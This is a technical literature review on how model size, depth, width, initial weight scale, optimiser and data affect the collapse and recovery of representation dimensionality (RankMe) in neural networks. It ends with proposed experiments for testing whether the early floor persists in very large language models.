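In *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026) trained about 3,050 small recurrent networks, which feed their hidden state back into themselves. Each network learned where six plants belong on a circular dial in summer and in winter, then learned six new plants, then returned to the first six. Each network had 50 hidden units, in either one block or two blocks of 25. Before training, Korte and colleagues multiplied each network's standard starting weights by 0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 2.

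They measured dimensionality as the number of principal components (directions ranked by how much variance they explain) needed to cover 99% of the variance in the hidden states for the 12 plants. In both designs, this number was high with large initial weights and fell sharply as the initial weights got smaller. The networks learned both sets of plants at every scale, so neither the task nor the number of units can explain the difference. Rescaling only the input weights had a smaller effect. An earlier paper from the same group, *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same result with the same design, so it is not an independent replication.

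Korte and colleagues interpret the change as a shift between two ways of learning. In the lazy regime, hidden representations stay close to their random starting values, and the network fits the data through tiny changes to its weights. In the feature-learning, or rich, regime, the representations change substantially. A fully lazy network would have no collapse and no floor, because its RankMe would stay at its initial value. Anything that makes a network lazier should therefore make the collapse shallower.

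However, Korte and colleagues took these measurements after the second set of plants, about 24,000 weight updates into training, not at the early floor. The count also can't exceed 11 because there are only 12 hidden states. Korte and colleagues caution that initial scale also affects the optimisation, so changing it doesn't vary dimensionality alone.

Saxe and colleagues' equation for linear networks gives some idea of what would happen at the floor. The table uses the earlier example of two patterns with strengths 3 and 1, and changes only a₀, which is how strongly the network represents each pattern at the start.

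| Initial strength a₀ | RankMe at the start | Lowest RankMe | RankMe at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 1.57 | 1.93 |
| 0.001 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 1.93 |

The task and the final solution are the same in all three rows, but the floor is lower when the weights start smaller, so the task alone does not determine the floor in this model. With smaller initial weights, the strong pattern gets further ahead before the weak one starts to grow. This fits a result cited in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), that linear networks with small enough initial weights follow a greedy path through low-rank solutions.

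### Deep networks start out partly collapsed

Depth can reduce dimensionality before any training. Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy (2024), in *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt*, passed 1,000 random inputs through an untrained network with 512 units per layer and measured the outputs after every five layers. The number of directions needed to cover a set share of the variance fell with depth.

The activation function, ReLU, is a likely cause. It replaces negative values with zero, so all its outputs share a positive component, which the next layer passes on. In a very wide ReLU network with random weights, two inputs that start at right angles have a cosine similarity of about 0.32 after one layer, 0.74 after five and 0.87 after ten. The shared component lowers RankMe when the activations are not centred. Zhang and colleagues centred the activations, so the differences between inputs must also have become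 concentrated in fewer directions.

The effect also appears in larger networks. The CLIP model maps images and captions into a shared space of 512 dimensions. In an untrained copy, 25 dimensions covered 99% of the variance for images, and 230 covered 99% for captions.

Zhang and colleagues argue that training can preserve such a collapse. They created 1,000 artificial image vectors and 1,000 text vectors that together varied in only 255 of 512 dimensions, then adjusted the vectors directly with CLIP's loss for 200,000 steps. The other 257 dimensions never gained any variance. In a real network, though, changing the weights can make the outputs vary in new directions.

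A low RankMe early in training can come from the initial weights, from training, or from both. Most of the rank-one collapses that Gowda and Mittal linked to depth and activation function probably came from the initial weights. In Billa's small transformers, most of the fall in RankMe happened during training. Residual connections should also weaken the effect of depth in transformers. Still, comparing the floors of shallow and deep models requires RankMe at step 0 as well as its minimum.

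### Depth also favours low rank during training

Huh and colleagues introduced the idea that deep networks tend toward low-rank representations, which they called the low-rank simplicity bias. According to *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), they conjectured that among all the functions a network can represent, the share with low-rank embeddings grows with depth, which would make training more likely to end at one of them. Zhang and colleagues' results with untrained networks fit this conjecture, since random weights alone gave lower-dimensional representations in deeper layers.

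Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026) show in *The Implicit Bias of Depth* that depth alone is enough to produce the bias, which other researchers attributed to weight decay. Their model treats the features of each training example as freely adjustable numbers and passes them through L linear layers to produce a score for each class. They train it on cross-entropy without weight decay.

The bias arises because a product of many matrices is larger when it uses fewer directions. Scale the feature matrix and the L weight matrices to length 1, where length is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and suppose that each uses r equally strong directions. Every singular value is then 1/√r, and the length of the product is

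r^(−L/2)

With ten classes, neural collapse uses nine directions. A solution with two directions has larger scores than neural collapse, by a factor of about 2 with one layer, 20 with four, and 1,800 with ten. Once every training example is classified correctly, larger scores reduce the loss further. Two directions separate the classes less well than nine, but with enough layers the larger scores more than make up for this.

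Garrod and colleagues prove that, as depth goes to infinity, the best solution within a restricted family has exactly two dimensions and spaces the classes evenly around a circle, for any number of classes above two. Billa proposes the same arrangement for modular arithmetic, but this result does not depend on arithmetic. So if a deep network ended training with its remainders on a circle, depth could be the reason. The order of the remainders would be more informative, because modular addition requires a constant step from each remainder to the next, whereas depth alone gives no reason for 7 to be as far from 8 as 8 is from 9.

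The theorem concerns the end of a very long training run. Garrod and colleagues also analysed the start, using special initial weights that keep the singular directions fixed. While the scores are small, the strength a of each direction grows at a rate roughly proportional to

a^(2L/(L + 1))

With one layer, the exponent is 1, and strong and weak directions grow at the same relative rate. With more layers, the exponent is above 1, and stronger directions grow proportionally faster. For example, if two directions in a three-layer network start at 0.02 and 0.01, the second is only at about 0.027 when the first reaches 0.1, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to 3.7.

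This happens early enough to matter for the floor, and the task has almost no effect on it. All the classes in the model are equally common and equally distinct, so random differences in the starting weights determine which directions survive. In Garrod and colleagues' example, the other directions never recover. The model could therefore explain why collapse would be deeper in deep networks, but it doesn't reproduce the fall and recovery in Billa's results.

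Garrod and colleagues added fully connected layers to ResNet-20, a convolutional network, and trained it to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The effective rank of the average scores for each class was about nine with one added layer and lower with more. The drop was larger for the digits, so the strength of the bias toward low rank depends on the data. Garrod and colleagues suggest that residual connections may explain why such low-rank solutions are rare in ordinary classifiers, which is another reason to expect a weaker effect in transformers.

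### Width can push the other way

In the same experiments, wider added layers generally led to a higher final rank. Garrod and colleagues explain that chance differences in the random starting weights average out in a very wide network, so the first updates push almost equally in all the directions that separate the classes. This leaves little inequality between those directions for depth to amplify.

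A flat floor could therefore result from two opposing effects that cancel out. Billa's larger transformers are wider and deeper than the smallest one, so greater width might raise the floor while greater depth lowers it. But this alone can't explain the contrast between modular arithmetic and multiplication. Both tasks use the same network and optimiser, so these settings would have to affect the two tasks differently.

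### A scaling rule that predicts a constant floor

The effect of width also depends on how the initial weights and learning rate change as a network grows. Under the usual rule, standard parametrisation, the variance of the initial weights is inversely proportional to the width, d, and all layers share one learning rate. The output is the sum of contributions from d hidden units, and training pushes these contributions the same way, so a given learning rate changes the output more in a wider network. *Unlocking Feature Learning in Gated Delta Networks at Scale* (2026) explains that the learning rate then has to shrink in proportion to 1/d to keep training stable, which pushes the network towards the lazy regime. In this regime, tiny changes in very many hidden units are enough to fit the data.

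Yang and Hu proposed maximal update parametrisation (μP) in 2021 to avoid this. It sets initial weights and learning rates layer by layer so that, at any width, each hidden activation has the same typical size and training changes it by the same typical amount. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) describes it as the only parametrisation with this property in the limit of large width. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) notes that the neural tangent parametrisation is also stable, but that the changes training makes to its features shrink to zero as width grows.

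Under μP, the hidden units of a very wide layer behave like independent draws from one distribution, so an average over the units settles at a fixed value as the layer widens. Each entry of the feature kernel HHᵀ/d is such an average, taken over the unit-by-unit products of two inputs' activations. The kernel's eigenvalues are the squared singular values of H divided by d. RankMe depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values, so it should settle too. With depth, data and training step held fixed, μP therefore predicts that the floor, whatever its value, stops depending on width when layers are very wide.

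Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained image networks and transformers of different widths under μP and compared their losses, predictions and internal representations. The table gives the approximate width beyond which the loss curves nearly matched.

| Data | Length of training | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
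| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | Four passes | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | One pass | 4,000 |

Feature kernels and the transformers' attention patterns also became more similar to those of the widest network as width increased. On ImageNet and text, networks of different widths matched each other early in training, and the narrower ones fell behind later. When the networks were trained on the same images many times, even the wide ones no longer converged to the same training loss.

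Networks with similar spectra can still learn different things. Vyas and colleagues also examined the tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output for another. At the end of training on CIFAR-5m, the kernel's eigenvalues were nearly the same at all widths, but its eigenvectors matched the task better in wider networks. RankMe would not detect this kind of difference.

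More recent work mostly supports the prediction for early training. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites findings that the benefits of μP appear mainly in the early stages, which is when the floor occurs. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) finds that a low-dimensional part of the training path is almost the same at every width. The rest can still vary, which could affect RankMe because it is sensitive to faint directions. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves that wider networks can realise a larger set of geometries, so any convergence must come from training, not the architecture.

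Standard parametrisation is still the most common choice, according to *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026). Networks trained this way learn features, plausibly because they have finite width and take larger steps than the theory allows. But their floors may depend on how the learning rate changes with width, and in Pythia the learning rate does change with width. *LpWM* (2026) adopts μP because, with a single learning rate, width's effects on optimisation can be confused with its effects on representations.

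### Why simple tasks might have constant floors

These results suggest another explanation for Billa's contrast between modular arithmetic and multiplication. Suppose the floor stops changing at a width of 100 for modular arithmetic but only at 2,000 for multiplication. Billa's narrowest model has a width of 128, so the modular arithmetic floor would look constant across all the models, while the multiplication floor would keep rising until the width reached 2,000. The first would appear scale-invariant and the second capacity-dependent, even though both level off once the model is wide enough. Initial scale and depth could also affect where they level off, so neither limit would have to equal the task's dimension.

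The explanation has two weaknesses. Vyas and colleagues found that networks agree across widths early in training even on hard tasks, so differences between widths should be smallest at the floor. Modular arithmetic and multiplication also take almost the same time to learn, so multiplication would have to be more complex in some way that learning time doesn't capture. Still, the explanation clearly predicts that under μP and at fixed depth, the floor for multiplication should level off as width increases.

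### The optimiser has more effect on later rank

The theoretical results on weight decay concern the end of training. Jacot's *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* shows that when a rank-1 function can fit the data, very deep networks with weight decay have optimal solutions in which some layer's representation is approximately rank 1. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) also connects weight decay to low rank in nonlinear networks.

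Weight decay is unlikely to be a major cause of a collapse that reaches its floor within a few hundred steps, because it shrinks the weights too slowly. In its common decoupled form, it multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay strength. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, and ignoring the gradient, this shrinks the weights by about 2% in 200 steps, 10% in 1,000 and 63% in 10,000.

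The learning rate may affect when a network reaches the floor more than how high the floor is. When steps are very small, halving the rate only doubles the number of steps a network needs to follow the same path, so it reaches the same floor later. Larger steps, momentum and noise from small batches can change the path. Garrod and colleagues name learning rate and batch size as possible influences on their results. Vyas and colleagues found that both affected the loss consistently across widths under μP, but they did not examine effects on rank.

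Muon, a newer optimiser, might affect the floor's height more directly. It whitens each update, making its singular values roughly equal. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* notes that this raises the effective rank of the gradient, and finds that training with Muon lacks the low-dimensional path that networks of different widths otherwise share. In the two-pattern example above, fully whitened updates would make both patterns grow together until the weak one was complete. RankMe would decline from 2.00 to 1.93 without dipping below its final value, so there would be no separate floor. If collapse happens because strong patterns grow first, Muon should make the collapse much shallower in real networks too.

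| Change | Effect on dimensionality | Stage of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller initial weights | Lower | Late in training (Korte and colleagues); early floor only in the linear theory |
| More depth, no training | Lower | Before training (Zhang and colleagues) |
| More depth, with training | Lower | End of training (Garrod and colleagues) |
| More width | Generally higher | End of training (Garrod and colleagues) |
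| More width under μP | Should level off at a width that depends on the task | Kernels before and after training (Vyas and colleagues); no floors |
| More weight decay | Lower | Final solution, in theory (*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*) |
| Muon | Higher for gradients, unknown for activations | During training (*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*) |
| Learning rate or batch size | Unclear | No measurement of rank in these studies |
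| Stronger attention to the right tokens | Milder collapse, by cosine similarity | Early collapse (Gopalani and Hu) |

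## Does dimensionality after training grow with model size?

Researchers have compared the dimensionality of trained networks across many more model sizes than they have for the early floor. These comparisons bear on the floor only by analogy, because a trained network has moved past it and learned its task. Two networks could both fall to two dimensions early in training and end with very different dimensionalities. The comparisons can show which measures tend to rise with width and how much the data matter after training.

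### Wider layers gain mostly faint directions

The feed-forward network in each transformer block expands the hidden vector into a wider inner layer and then compresses it. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) varied the width of this inner layer while keeping the length of the hidden vector fixed. They started from designs with 70, 130 and 250 million parameters and trained each from scratch on web text at eight inner widths, between one and eight times the length of the hidden vector. The table shows the narrowest and widest versions of each design.

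| Base model | Inner width | Participation ratio | RankMe (covariance form) | RankMe as share of width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 512 | 11 | 112 | 22% |
| 70M | 4,096 | 46 | 975 | 24% |
| 130M | 768 | 14 | 135 | 18% |
| 130M | 6,144 | 53 | 1,257 | 20% |
| 250M | 768 | 20 | 221 | 29% |
| 250M | 6,144 | 80 | 1,777 | 29% |

Jha and Reagen fitted power laws in which doubling the width multiplies RankMe by about 1.8 to 2.1 but the participation ratio by only about 1.3 to 1.5. They conclude that extra width mostly adds low-variance directions, while the number of high-variance directions levels off early.

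The faster growth of RankMe is well supported, since it had the larger exponent in all eight combinations of model size and normalisation scheme with a reported fit. The levelling off is more doubtful. In the 70M model, the participation ratio stayed between 10 and 21 up to six times the base width, then jumped to 48 at seven times. All three models had their two highest participation ratios at the two largest widths. For the 70M and 250M models, the confidence intervals for the exponent include both zero and one, so the data are compatible with either no growth or proportional growth.

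Layer width seems to matter more than the number of parameters. The 130M and 250M models have the same eight inner widths, and RankMe was higher in the larger model at only five of them.

If the number of faint directions grows in the same way at the floor, this could explain Billa's rising floors for multiplication. But the inner layer is a different part of the network from the hidden vector, and in the 130M model the power laws became stable only after about 5,000 training steps, long after the floor typically occurs.

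Extra width can also cause a collapse. In one version of the 250M model, Jha and Reagen placed layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, after each part of the block instead of before it. Training was stable at the narrowest inner width. At 2.67 and 4 times that width, one or two directions came to account for most of the variance within the first few thousand steps. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, ended above 1,400, compared with 27 for the narrow version. Normalising the feed-forward weights prevented the collapse, and the two wider versions then reached perplexities of 25 and 24. So whether extra width raises or lowers dimensionality can depend on a detail of the architecture.

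### A tightly wound curve

The hidden vectors also spread into more directions in wider models. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) studied seven trained Pythia models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. They collected the last token's vector in every layer for samples of 10,000 short sequences and averaged the dimensionality over the layers.

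The linear measure of dimensionality was the number of principal components needed to cover 99% of the variance. The estimate of intrinsic dimension used the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours.

On passages from the Pile, linear dimension grew at a nearly constant rate of about 0.81 per additional hidden unit. Intrinsic dimension grew by only about 0.0017 per unit, so Lee and colleagues describe it as robust to model size.

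That slope looks small because it is measured per hidden unit. The hidden vector has 128 entries in the smallest model and 5,120 in the largest, so the slope implies an increase of nearly nine intrinsic dimensions, which is substantial when the values are only in the tens. The trend on the Pile is also statistically significant. Intrinsic dimension does grow with model size, but far more slowly than width, which increases fortyfold.

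A curve that winds through many directions shows how linear dimension can grow so much faster than intrinsic dimension. Let a point travel round a closed loop, with its position given by an angle θ, and give it the coordinates

cos θ, sin θ, (cos 2θ)/2, (sin 2θ)/2, (cos 3θ)/3, (sin 3θ)/3, …

The angle alone determines every coordinate, so the intrinsic dimension is 1 however many coordinates there are. But each new frequency extends the curve into two more directions, perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and a wider network has room for more frequencies.

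| Frequencies | Directions occupied | Participation ratio | Components for 99% of variance | RankMe | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 4.4 | 18 | 15 | 1 |
| 100 | 200 | 4.9 | 76 | 79 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 5.0 | 114 | 359 | 1 |

The higher frequencies are weaker, so they barely affect the participation ratio, which cannot exceed 5 for this curve. RankMe, computed here from singular values, keeps rising.

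Lee and colleagues also varied the data. They generated 17-word sentences from a template with 12 slots and 50 possible words per slot. In the most varied set, they filled every slot independently. In the least varied set, they tied the slots together in groups of four, which left three free choices per sentence.

Each additional hidden unit added 0.46 linear dimensions on the most varied sentences and 0.36 on the least varied. The effect of width on dimensionality therefore depends on how varied the data are.

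Intrinsic dimension depended more on the data than on model size. In models of several sizes, it was about 25 higher for the most varied sentences than for the least varied. The fitted trend for the most varied set implies a rise of only about 11 from the smallest model to the largest, and that trend is not statistically significant. But intrinsic dimension is not simply the number of free choices, since the two sets differ by only nine of them.

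Pythia 160M was an exception to the pattern for linear dimension. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words in each sentence, fewer than 50 components covered 99% of the variance in its middle layers. A few entries of the hidden vector were so large that they hid the variation in the others. Pythia 160M is also the smallest language model Billa compared, so similarly large entries could distort that comparison if they appear early enough in training.

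Lee and colleagues also tracked Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters during training. Intrinsic dimension fell sharply before step 1,000 at all three sizes, and the linear measure changed abruptly at about the same time. This extends the evidence for an early collapse to a nonlinear measure, but they analyzed when the collapse happens, not how low the dimension falls.

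### Most of the variance comes from context

Dimension counts don't show what the variation consists of. Under full neural collapse, a language model would map all contexts followed by the same token to the same hidden vector. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) looked for signs of this in 230 small language models trained on children's stories. The models had 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, widths from 64 to 1,024 and depths from 1 to 12 layers.

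Larger models came closer to neural collapse, with less variation among the contexts of each token relative to the distances between tokens. Width had a stronger effect than depth. Being closer to collapse does not necessarily mean using fewer dimensions. The stories contain 29,233 different tokens, far too many for the standard arrangement, in which K classes occupy K − 1 dimensions. Instead, the average vectors for the tokens spread more evenly over a sphere as the models grew, and a perfectly even spread would fill every available dimension.

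The reported fall in variation may also be partly due to how it was measured. The usual ratio divides the variance within tokens by the squared distance between their averages, so scaling every hidden vector equally doesn't change it. Wu and Papyan divided by the squared distance a second time, to give more weight to tokens that are hard to tell apart. This means that doubling the length of every hidden vector cuts their result to a quarter, although the geometry is otherwise unchanged. Their average vectors did get longer as width increased.

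*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) reports that this version of the measure had created a false trend, spanning two orders of magnitude, in Abrahao's earlier work. With the usual ratio, there was no consistent trend with size. Abrahao did not reanalyse Wu and Papyan's models, so their trend may still be partly real.

To avoid the problem, Abrahao divided the total variance into shares, which have no units. Abrahao used hidden vectors from the second-to-last layer of 14 trained GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, grouped the vectors by the token that came next, and sorted those tokens into ten categories.

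| Source of variation | Share in 13 models | Share in GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts followed by the same token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens within a category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

Abrahao treats GPT-2 XL as a degenerate case because its category averages lie almost on one line. In the other models, the shares stayed within these ranges across a hundredfold difference in parameters, with no consistent trend. They also hardly changed when the number of tokens covered rose from about 500 to about 25,000. Abrahao concludes that the data, not the model's capacity, determine the allocation.

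However, dimensionality can rise even if the shares stay stable. If a larger model spread each kind of variation over twice as many directions, RankMe would double and the shares would stay the same.

Abrahao also proves that some of this variation has to exist. Take a category with only two tokens, and suppose that the choice between them depends on the context. The hidden vectors for those contexts then can't all be the same. If D is their average squared distance from their mean,

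D ≥ 16 q(1 − q) I / R²

Here q is the average probability the model gives to one of the two tokens within the category. I is the mutual information between token and context, which measures how much the context reduces uncertainty about which of the two tokens comes next. R is an upper limit on the distance between the two tokens' rows in the output matrix.

The proof starts from the fact that an informative context must change the model's probabilities. These are a logistic function of the difference between the two tokens' scores, and the function's slope is at most 1/4, so a given change in probability requires a minimum change in that difference. The scores are linear in the hidden vector, so the vector must vary too, although it can vary less if the two output rows are far apart. If both tokens are equally likely on average and the context nearly determines which one comes next, I is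 about 0.69 and D must be at least about 2.8/R².

The bound sets a minimum variance but not a minimum number of dimensions, because all the required variation can lie along one direction, the difference between the two output rows. It is therefore not a lower limit on RankMe. Abrahao proved the bound only for two-token categories and conjectured it for larger ones. In 286 token pairs from four trained models, the variance of the score difference always exceeded its own lower bound, typically by a factor of about 21.

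Comparisons between models give better evidence that the data has an effect. Token averages were more widely spread in categories where the choice of token depends more on context. When Abrahao grouped tokens by part of speech, one model's estimates of this dependence predicted the spread in another model for all 12 ordered pairs of the four models tested. A property of the text probably explains this better than a peculiarity of any one model.

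Abrahao also followed the shares through Pythia's training. The share due to categories began to rise between steps 32 and 64 at every size with checkpoints in that window, then peaked at 15 to 21% by step 512. This period overlaps with the one in which Billa found Pythia's floors, so the hidden vectors are already grouping by broad kinds of token around the time when dimensionality is lowest. A shared drift alone couldn't produce this grouping, since the shares are computed from centred vectors.

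### Small vision networks collapse on large datasets

The idea that collapse depends on a model's capacity relative to its data comes from self-supervised vision. *Understanding Collapse in Non-Contrastive Siamese Representation Learning* (Li, Efros and Pathak, 2022) studied SimSiam, a method that trains a network to predict the representation of one altered copy of an image from that of another. The training objective doesn't push the representations of different images apart, so a network could make perfect predictions by giving every image the same representation.

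Li, Efros and Pathak trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on between 1% and 100% of ImageNet, for 500,000 steps each time. None of its 512 dimensions collapsed with 1% of the images, but with 5% or more, about 80 singular values fell to zero and many others shrank. The larger ResNet-50 did not collapse even on the full dataset. They conclude that collapse occurs when a network is too small for the complexity of its data.

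Their experiments also show that parameter count is a poor measure of capacity. The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of a linear classifier that uses the finished representations from networks trained on the full dataset.

| Layers | Length of representation | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 512 | 11.7M | 30.0% |
| 34 | 512 | 21.8M | 16.8% |
| 50 | 512 | 31.9M | 17.5% |
| 26 | 2,048 | 16.0M | 61.7% |
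| 50 | 2,048 | 25.6M | 68.1% |

Adding layers without widening the network made the results worse, with ResNet-34 collapsing more than ResNet-18. The networks with wider representations did much better, but they also use a different type of block, so the improvement may not come from width alone.

Capacity relative to data can't be the whole explanation, because the order of the images mattered too. When Li, Efros and Pathak split ImageNet into 100 parts and trained ResNet-18 on one part at a time, it no longer collapsed and its accuracy rose to 44.5%, although the images and the number of steps were the same as before. The training method also mattered, since ResNet-18 did not collapse with BYOL or MoCo-v3, two other self-supervised methods. BYOL has the same loss as SimSiam, but it takes its targets from a slowly updated copy of the network.

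A ratio of capacity to complexity seems to fit only part of Billa's results. It could explain the effect of model size, since every model might be large enough for modular arithmetic while multiplication keeps benefiting from extra size. But the ratio also predicts that more complex data should lead to fewer dimensions in a network of fixed size. If multiplication is the more complex task, its floor should therefore be lower than the floor for modular arithmetic, but it is higher. The SimSiam collapse also deepened as training went on, whereas the networks in Billa's study recovered from theirs.

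Evidence from supervised image networks suggests that the training data affects dimensionality. Konz and Mazurowski (2024) found that, across datasets, the peak intrinsic dimension among a network's layers correlates with the intrinsic dimension of its training images. This doesn't rule out an additional effect of model size.

### Larger embedding tables can go unused

Recommendation models store a vector, called an embedding, for each user, product or other item, and combine these embeddings to predict what someone will choose. Making the embeddings longer is an easy way to enlarge the model, but it often improves the predictions very little. *On the Embedding Collapse When Scaling Up Recommendation Models* (Guo, Pan and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to embeddings that occupy only a small part of the available space.

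Guo and colleagues trace the collapse to the way these models combine embeddings. Suppose a prediction depends on the dot product of two vectors, u and v. The gradient for u points along v. If all the vectors that u is combined with lie in a few directions, training can push u only along those directions, however many entries it has. One collapsed set of embeddings can therefore limit the dimensionality of the others. To address this, they use several sets of embeddings, each with its own way of combining them, which reduced the collapse and increased the benefit of making models larger.

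*Understanding Embedding Scaling in Collaborative Filtering* (2025) also cites evidence from Ardalani and colleagues that adding parameters improves recommendation models less than adding data. Neither result concerns an early minimum, but the embedding collapse is a clear case of extra width adding capacity that the network hardly uses.

### Size, data or both

The effect of size is clearest for linear measures that count faint directions, and the effect of data is clearest for intrinsic dimension.

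| Result in trained networks | What it favours |
|---|---|
| RankMe of the inner layer grows almost in proportion to its width (Jha and Reagen) | Size |
| Linear dimension of hidden vectors grows with width (Lee and colleagues) | Size |
| Intrinsic dimension depends more on the variety of the sentences than on model size (Lee and colleagues) | Data |
| Peak intrinsic dimension tracks that of the images (Konz and Mazurowski) | Data |
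| Shares of variance are similar across a hundredfold range of sizes (Abrahao) | Data, for the shares but not for the number of dimensions |
| Extra width adds more linear dimensions when sentences are more varied (Lee and colleagues) | Interaction |
| Small SimSiam networks collapse on large datasets (Li, Efros and Pathak) | Interaction, which also depends on data order |
| Longer embeddings stay in a small subspace (Guo and colleagues) | Neither; the way the model combines embeddings limits them |

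## Which experiments would show whether the floor persists in very large models?

Billa proposes measuring the floor for modular arithmetic at billions of parameters, and checking whether a model with a hundredth of the parameters can be used to predict how the larger model's geometry develops. If the modular arithmetic floor moved away from two, Billa would treat its constant value as an artefact of the range of model sizes tested, 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Both tests are worth running, but measuring the floor can't identify its cause.

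### Why a floor of two at large scale would not settle the question

A floor of two at billions of parameters would be explained equally well by a circle of remainders or by a shared direction learned from the answer frequencies. Haggi-Mani and Rish similarly attribute the value of 1.7 in their short-correlation network to an encoding of the overall token frequencies. Maximal update parametrisation (μP) also predicts a constant floor in very wide networks, whatever determines its height.

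A floor other than two in a larger model would be just as hard to interpret. Billa trained the three smallest models with a peak learning rate of 0.0003 and the three largest with 0.0001. Both rates rise over the first 1,000 steps, so the larger models trained at a third of the smaller models' rate throughout the collapse. If a model with billions of parameters trained at an even lower rate and had a different floor, the learning rate could be the cause rather than the model's size.

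### Width, depth and learning rate

A transformer of Billa's design with L layers and width d has about 12Ld² parameters. Billa's smallest model has 2 layers and a width of 128, and the largest has 12 layers and a width of 1,024, so the two dimensions grow almost in step. Two series of models would separate them:

| Series | Fixed | Varied | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 12 layers | Widths of 128, 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 | 2.4M to 9.7B |
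| Depth | Width of 1,024 | 3, 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96 layers | 38M to 1.2B |

The width and depth series share one configuration, 12 layers and a width of 1,024, which is that of Billa's largest model. Every model should use the same learning-rate rule, preferably μP. Standard μP covers only changes in width, so the depth series also needs a rule for scaling what each layer adds to the hidden state.

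A separate experiment should vary the learning rate at a fixed model size. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template in its training runs on small language models. Three runs with 31 million parameters used the same data, data order and starting weights, and differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix, which was 0.25, 1 or 4 times the standard rate. A fourth run halved the warmup, the period in which the learning rate rises, from 1,430 to 715 steps. A higher rate made the output matrix develop earlier but hardly changed the final loss. The paper did not study the floor, but the gradient reaches the hidden states through the output matrix, so that matrix's learning rate could well affect how far they collapse.

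Each configuration needs several random seeds. *Force without transmission* (2026), a study of deliberately induced collapse in small language models, tested two depths with five seeds each, then repeated the experiment with five new seeds per depth under the same rules. Repeating the key comparison this way would guard against choosing the analysis after seeing the results.

### Catching the minimum

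Billa's checkpoints were 100 steps apart during the collapse. Researchers could instead measure dimensionality every five steps, on the same schedule for every model, which would give 200 readings over the first 1,000 steps. They wouldn't need to save the network each time, because they can pass a fixed set of examples through it during training and store only the hidden states. *Force without transmission* similarly measured the rank of the last block every ten steps on a fixed batch.

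*Force without transmission* used a 50-step running median to judge recovery. Measuring the floor as the lowest value of that median would help keep noise in the extra readings from lowering the estimate. The estimate would be slightly above the true minimum if the dip were very brief, so the window should be the same for every model and much shorter than the dip.

Using 100 examples instead of Billa's 200 would give RankMe the same ceiling at every width in the series. Researchers should fix the token position in advance and report RankMe and stable rank with and without centring.

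He et al. found a large shared component in the output matrices of Pythia and OLMo-2. After early training, the average row of each matrix lined up almost exactly with the matrix's strongest direction, and subtracting that average made the strongest direction much less dominant. They measured weights rather than hidden states, but their results show how much centring can change the apparent geometry of a language model.

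Many transformers multiply each entry of the last hidden vector by a learned number, called a gain, just before the output matrix. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of the output matrix leaves every prediction unchanged, provided that the input embeddings don't share weights with the output matrix and that the matching bias in the normalisation step, if there is one, doubles too. But this change stretches the hidden states along one axis, which can change RankMe. Two networks that make identical predictions can therefore have different floors. Measuring the hidden states before the gain is applied avoids this problem.

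### Tasks with an adjustable dimension

Ordinary classification tasks are unsuitable for testing task dimension because two dimensions are enough to select any one of many answers. Using random answers with controlled probabilities solves this problem.

Suppose the network reads 18 random bits and must output one of 64 symbols, each with its own six-bit code. In a task of dimension r, the input determines r signals, one for each of the first r bits of the code. Each of these bits matches its signal except with probability ε, and coin flips decide the remaining bits. All 64 symbols are equally common for every r.

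Write the signals as s₁ to sᵣ and the code bits as a₁ to aᵣ, each equal to +1 or −1. The best possible prediction gives each symbol the score

β(s₁a₁ + … + sᵣaᵣ), where β = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε)

The table of these scores, with one row per input and one column per symbol, has rank r. Adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the softmax output, but it can't lower the rank here. A linear readout therefore needs exactly r dimensions to make the best predictions, and researchers can set r anywhere from 1 to 6.

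The amount of information to learn would normally grow with r, but error rates of 11%, 21%, 30% and 33% for r = 1, 2, 4 and 6 keep it at about half a bit per answer. Difficulty can also vary independently. Each signal is a single input bit in an easy version and the parity of three bits in a hard version, while the inputs, answer frequencies and 20-token length stay the same. The hard version matters most, because a network may learn the easy one during the collapse.

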